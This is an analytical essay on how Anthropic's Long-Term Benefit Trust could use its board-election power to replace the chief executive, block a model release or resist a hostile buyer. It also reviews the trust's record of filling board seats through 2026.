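Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has misled them about a dangerous model. They can't dismiss him themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that their power works through the board, and the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management. They would have to proceed like this:

1. The trustees present their evidence to the directors they elected. They can replace any who won't act.
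2. Those directors propose a new chief executive. If the board has seven members and the trust has filled all four of its seats, they win by four votes to three.
3. The founders can keep Amodei on the board as a director, because they elect the other members.
4. The founders and employees can try to override the trust and undo the decision.

The trustees should prevail at first, because a board can meet within hours, while a vote of thousands of employees would probably take longer. But the new chief executive would have to run a company whose other founders still held most of the general votes and might want Amodei back. The founders have already left one employer together, and many employees could find work elsewhere immediately.

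The trustees' chances would therefore depend on their evidence and on how many founders they could persuade. If four founders supported the dismissal, the others couldn't use the Class F share against it. This gives the trustees a reason to talk to the founders first, but doing so would probably warn Amodei.

The power is much more useful in a planned succession. If Amodei wanted to retire, the trust's directors could insist on a replacement who took safety seriously, and nobody would have a reason to call for an override.

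### The founders want a release that directors oppose

In the second case, the founders want to release a model, but the directors elected by the trust think it is too dangerous. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them directly, because shareholders don't vote on releases. The board can order managers not to release the model.

But the directors first have to find out about it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, two company officials decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust has no right to approve releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that belong to the trust, so the trust's directors are at least well placed to ask questions.

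If they forced a vote, the result would depend on whether the trust had filled all its seats. Before the listing, the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill, and the chief executive could usually break a tie. The table assumes these rules still apply.

| Situation | For the release | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 3 | 4 | The board blocks the release |
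| One of the trust's seats empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, and the release goes ahead |
| All seats filled, but one of the trust's directors sides with the founders | 4 | 3 | The release goes ahead |

The second row describes Anthropic's board in early October 2026, when one of the trust's seats was empty. The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. One vacancy among the trust's seats is therefore enough to leave its directors tied with the rest of the board.

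If the directors blocked the release, the founders couldn't dismiss them, since only the trust can remove the directors it elects. The founders would have to persuade the trustees, win over one director or ask employees to support an override. It would be hard to get employees to openly support releasing a model that the company's own directors had called dangerous. The trust is probably most effective in this situation, because stopping one release requires much less of a fight than dismissing a chief executive.

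### An investor buys most of the public shares

An investor who bought 60% of the Class A shares would have at most about 30% of the general votes, because all Class A shares together carry at most 49.9%. Even if she bought every Class A share, she would lose any vote in which the founders agreed with one another, because their single share carries more votes. She would also have no power over the directors elected by the trust.

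An outside investor could buy non-voting Class N shares, which generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This would increase the investor's portion of the 49.9% of votes the founders don't hold, but it wouldn't threaten the founders' majority, because the new Class A shares only divide the same 49.9% among more shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, notes Anthropic's warning that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover more difficult.

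Her best opportunity would be a disagreement that left the founders without a majority. The Class F votes would then follow the Class A shares in proportion, so her 60% of the Class A votes would give her 60% of all the general votes, enough to win. Legal 500 praises this tie-breaker because it defaults to the public. It works well while thousands of people own the public shares, but it gives a single large buyer a reason to wait for the founders to disagree.

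After the founders' share lapsed, a buyer with most of the Class A votes could elect directors to the seats the trust doesn't control. Because directors serve three-year terms, filling those seats might take several annual meetings. Directors chosen by the trust would still hold a majority, unless the trust had been dissolved. The Standard reports that even if the Class T share passed to someone else, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

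The structure is therefore strong against a hostile buyer, and investors knew this when they bought the shares. It protects less against ordinary pressure to earn more. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spends billions. Investors who can't outvote the founders can still sell, which lowers the value of founders' and employees' stock. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such targets can put pressure on a company even without a shareholder vote.

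### How the trust has used its power

The trust has been slow to use its main power, the right to elect directors.

| Date | What happened | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The trust was due to elect its first director | 0 |
| May 2024 | It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive | 1 |
| November 2024 | Its right to elect a majority was fully in place | 1 |
| May 2025 | It elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix | 2 |
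| February 2026 | Liddell joined the board | 3 |
| April 2026 | It elected Narasimhan | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | His seat was still empty | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust. The trust got a majority about 17 months after gaining the right to one, then lost it within weeks. Anthropic made some important decisions while the trust had no majority. It dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, before the trust gained its majority, and planned the founders' share after the trust had lost it.

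The trustees have changed too. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano left in 2024 for a US government post and is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has also left. In a statement published by Anthropic, he said he was grateful that the company was "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, has been chair since the start.

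Newer trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgement would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the original five trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experience in running institutions helps trustees choose directors, but those who can't assess a safety argument themselves will find it harder to tell when a chief executive is wrong about one.

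The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, dismissed a manager or blocked a decision that management wanted. The Responsible Scaling Policy now lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report, but no one has reported that it forced one on unwilling managers.

### Partnership or weakness?

A sympathetic observer can explain this record by saying that the trust never needed to confront Anthropic's leaders because they mostly wanted what the trustees wanted. The company delayed training new models and let METR's evaluators in without any threat from the trustees. Managers may also have dropped plans that they expected the trust's directors to oppose. The trustees may have filled board seats slowly because they wanted good directors without conflicts of interest, who are hard to find when so many experienced executives do business with AI companies.

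On this view, the trust could even have welcomed the founders' share. The trust elects directors but can't vote on mergers or shareholder proposals, which investors in a listed company would have decided alone without the founders' majority. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which somewhat reduces their reasons to chase profit.

A sceptic would answer that the trust stayed quiet when Anthropic repealed its best-known safety promise, and again when the founders took control of most shareholder votes. The trust probably could have stopped the founders from taking that control. Delaware law requires a board to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust could have filled its empty board seat and replaced any of its directors who supported the plan. No public record shows whether the trustees agreed with the founders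 or thought the matter wasn't worth a fight.

The absence of a public clash is weak evidence about whether the trust is strong or powerless. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If a strong trust had a 20% chance of clashing openly with management by now, and a powerless one had none, three years without a clash should lower the chance that the trust is strong only from 50% to about 44%.

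The empty seat is better evidence, because the trustees could have filled it without a quarrel. Trustees who intended to use their majority in a crisis would want to have it beforehand. They may have been close to choosing someone in October, and five months isn't long for a company board to find a director, but it is a long time for the trust to lack the vote on which its power over a release depends. Anthropic could fix this by letting a trustee sit as a temporary director whenever one of the trust's seats is empty, or by suspending the chief executive's casting vote until the trust has filled the seat.
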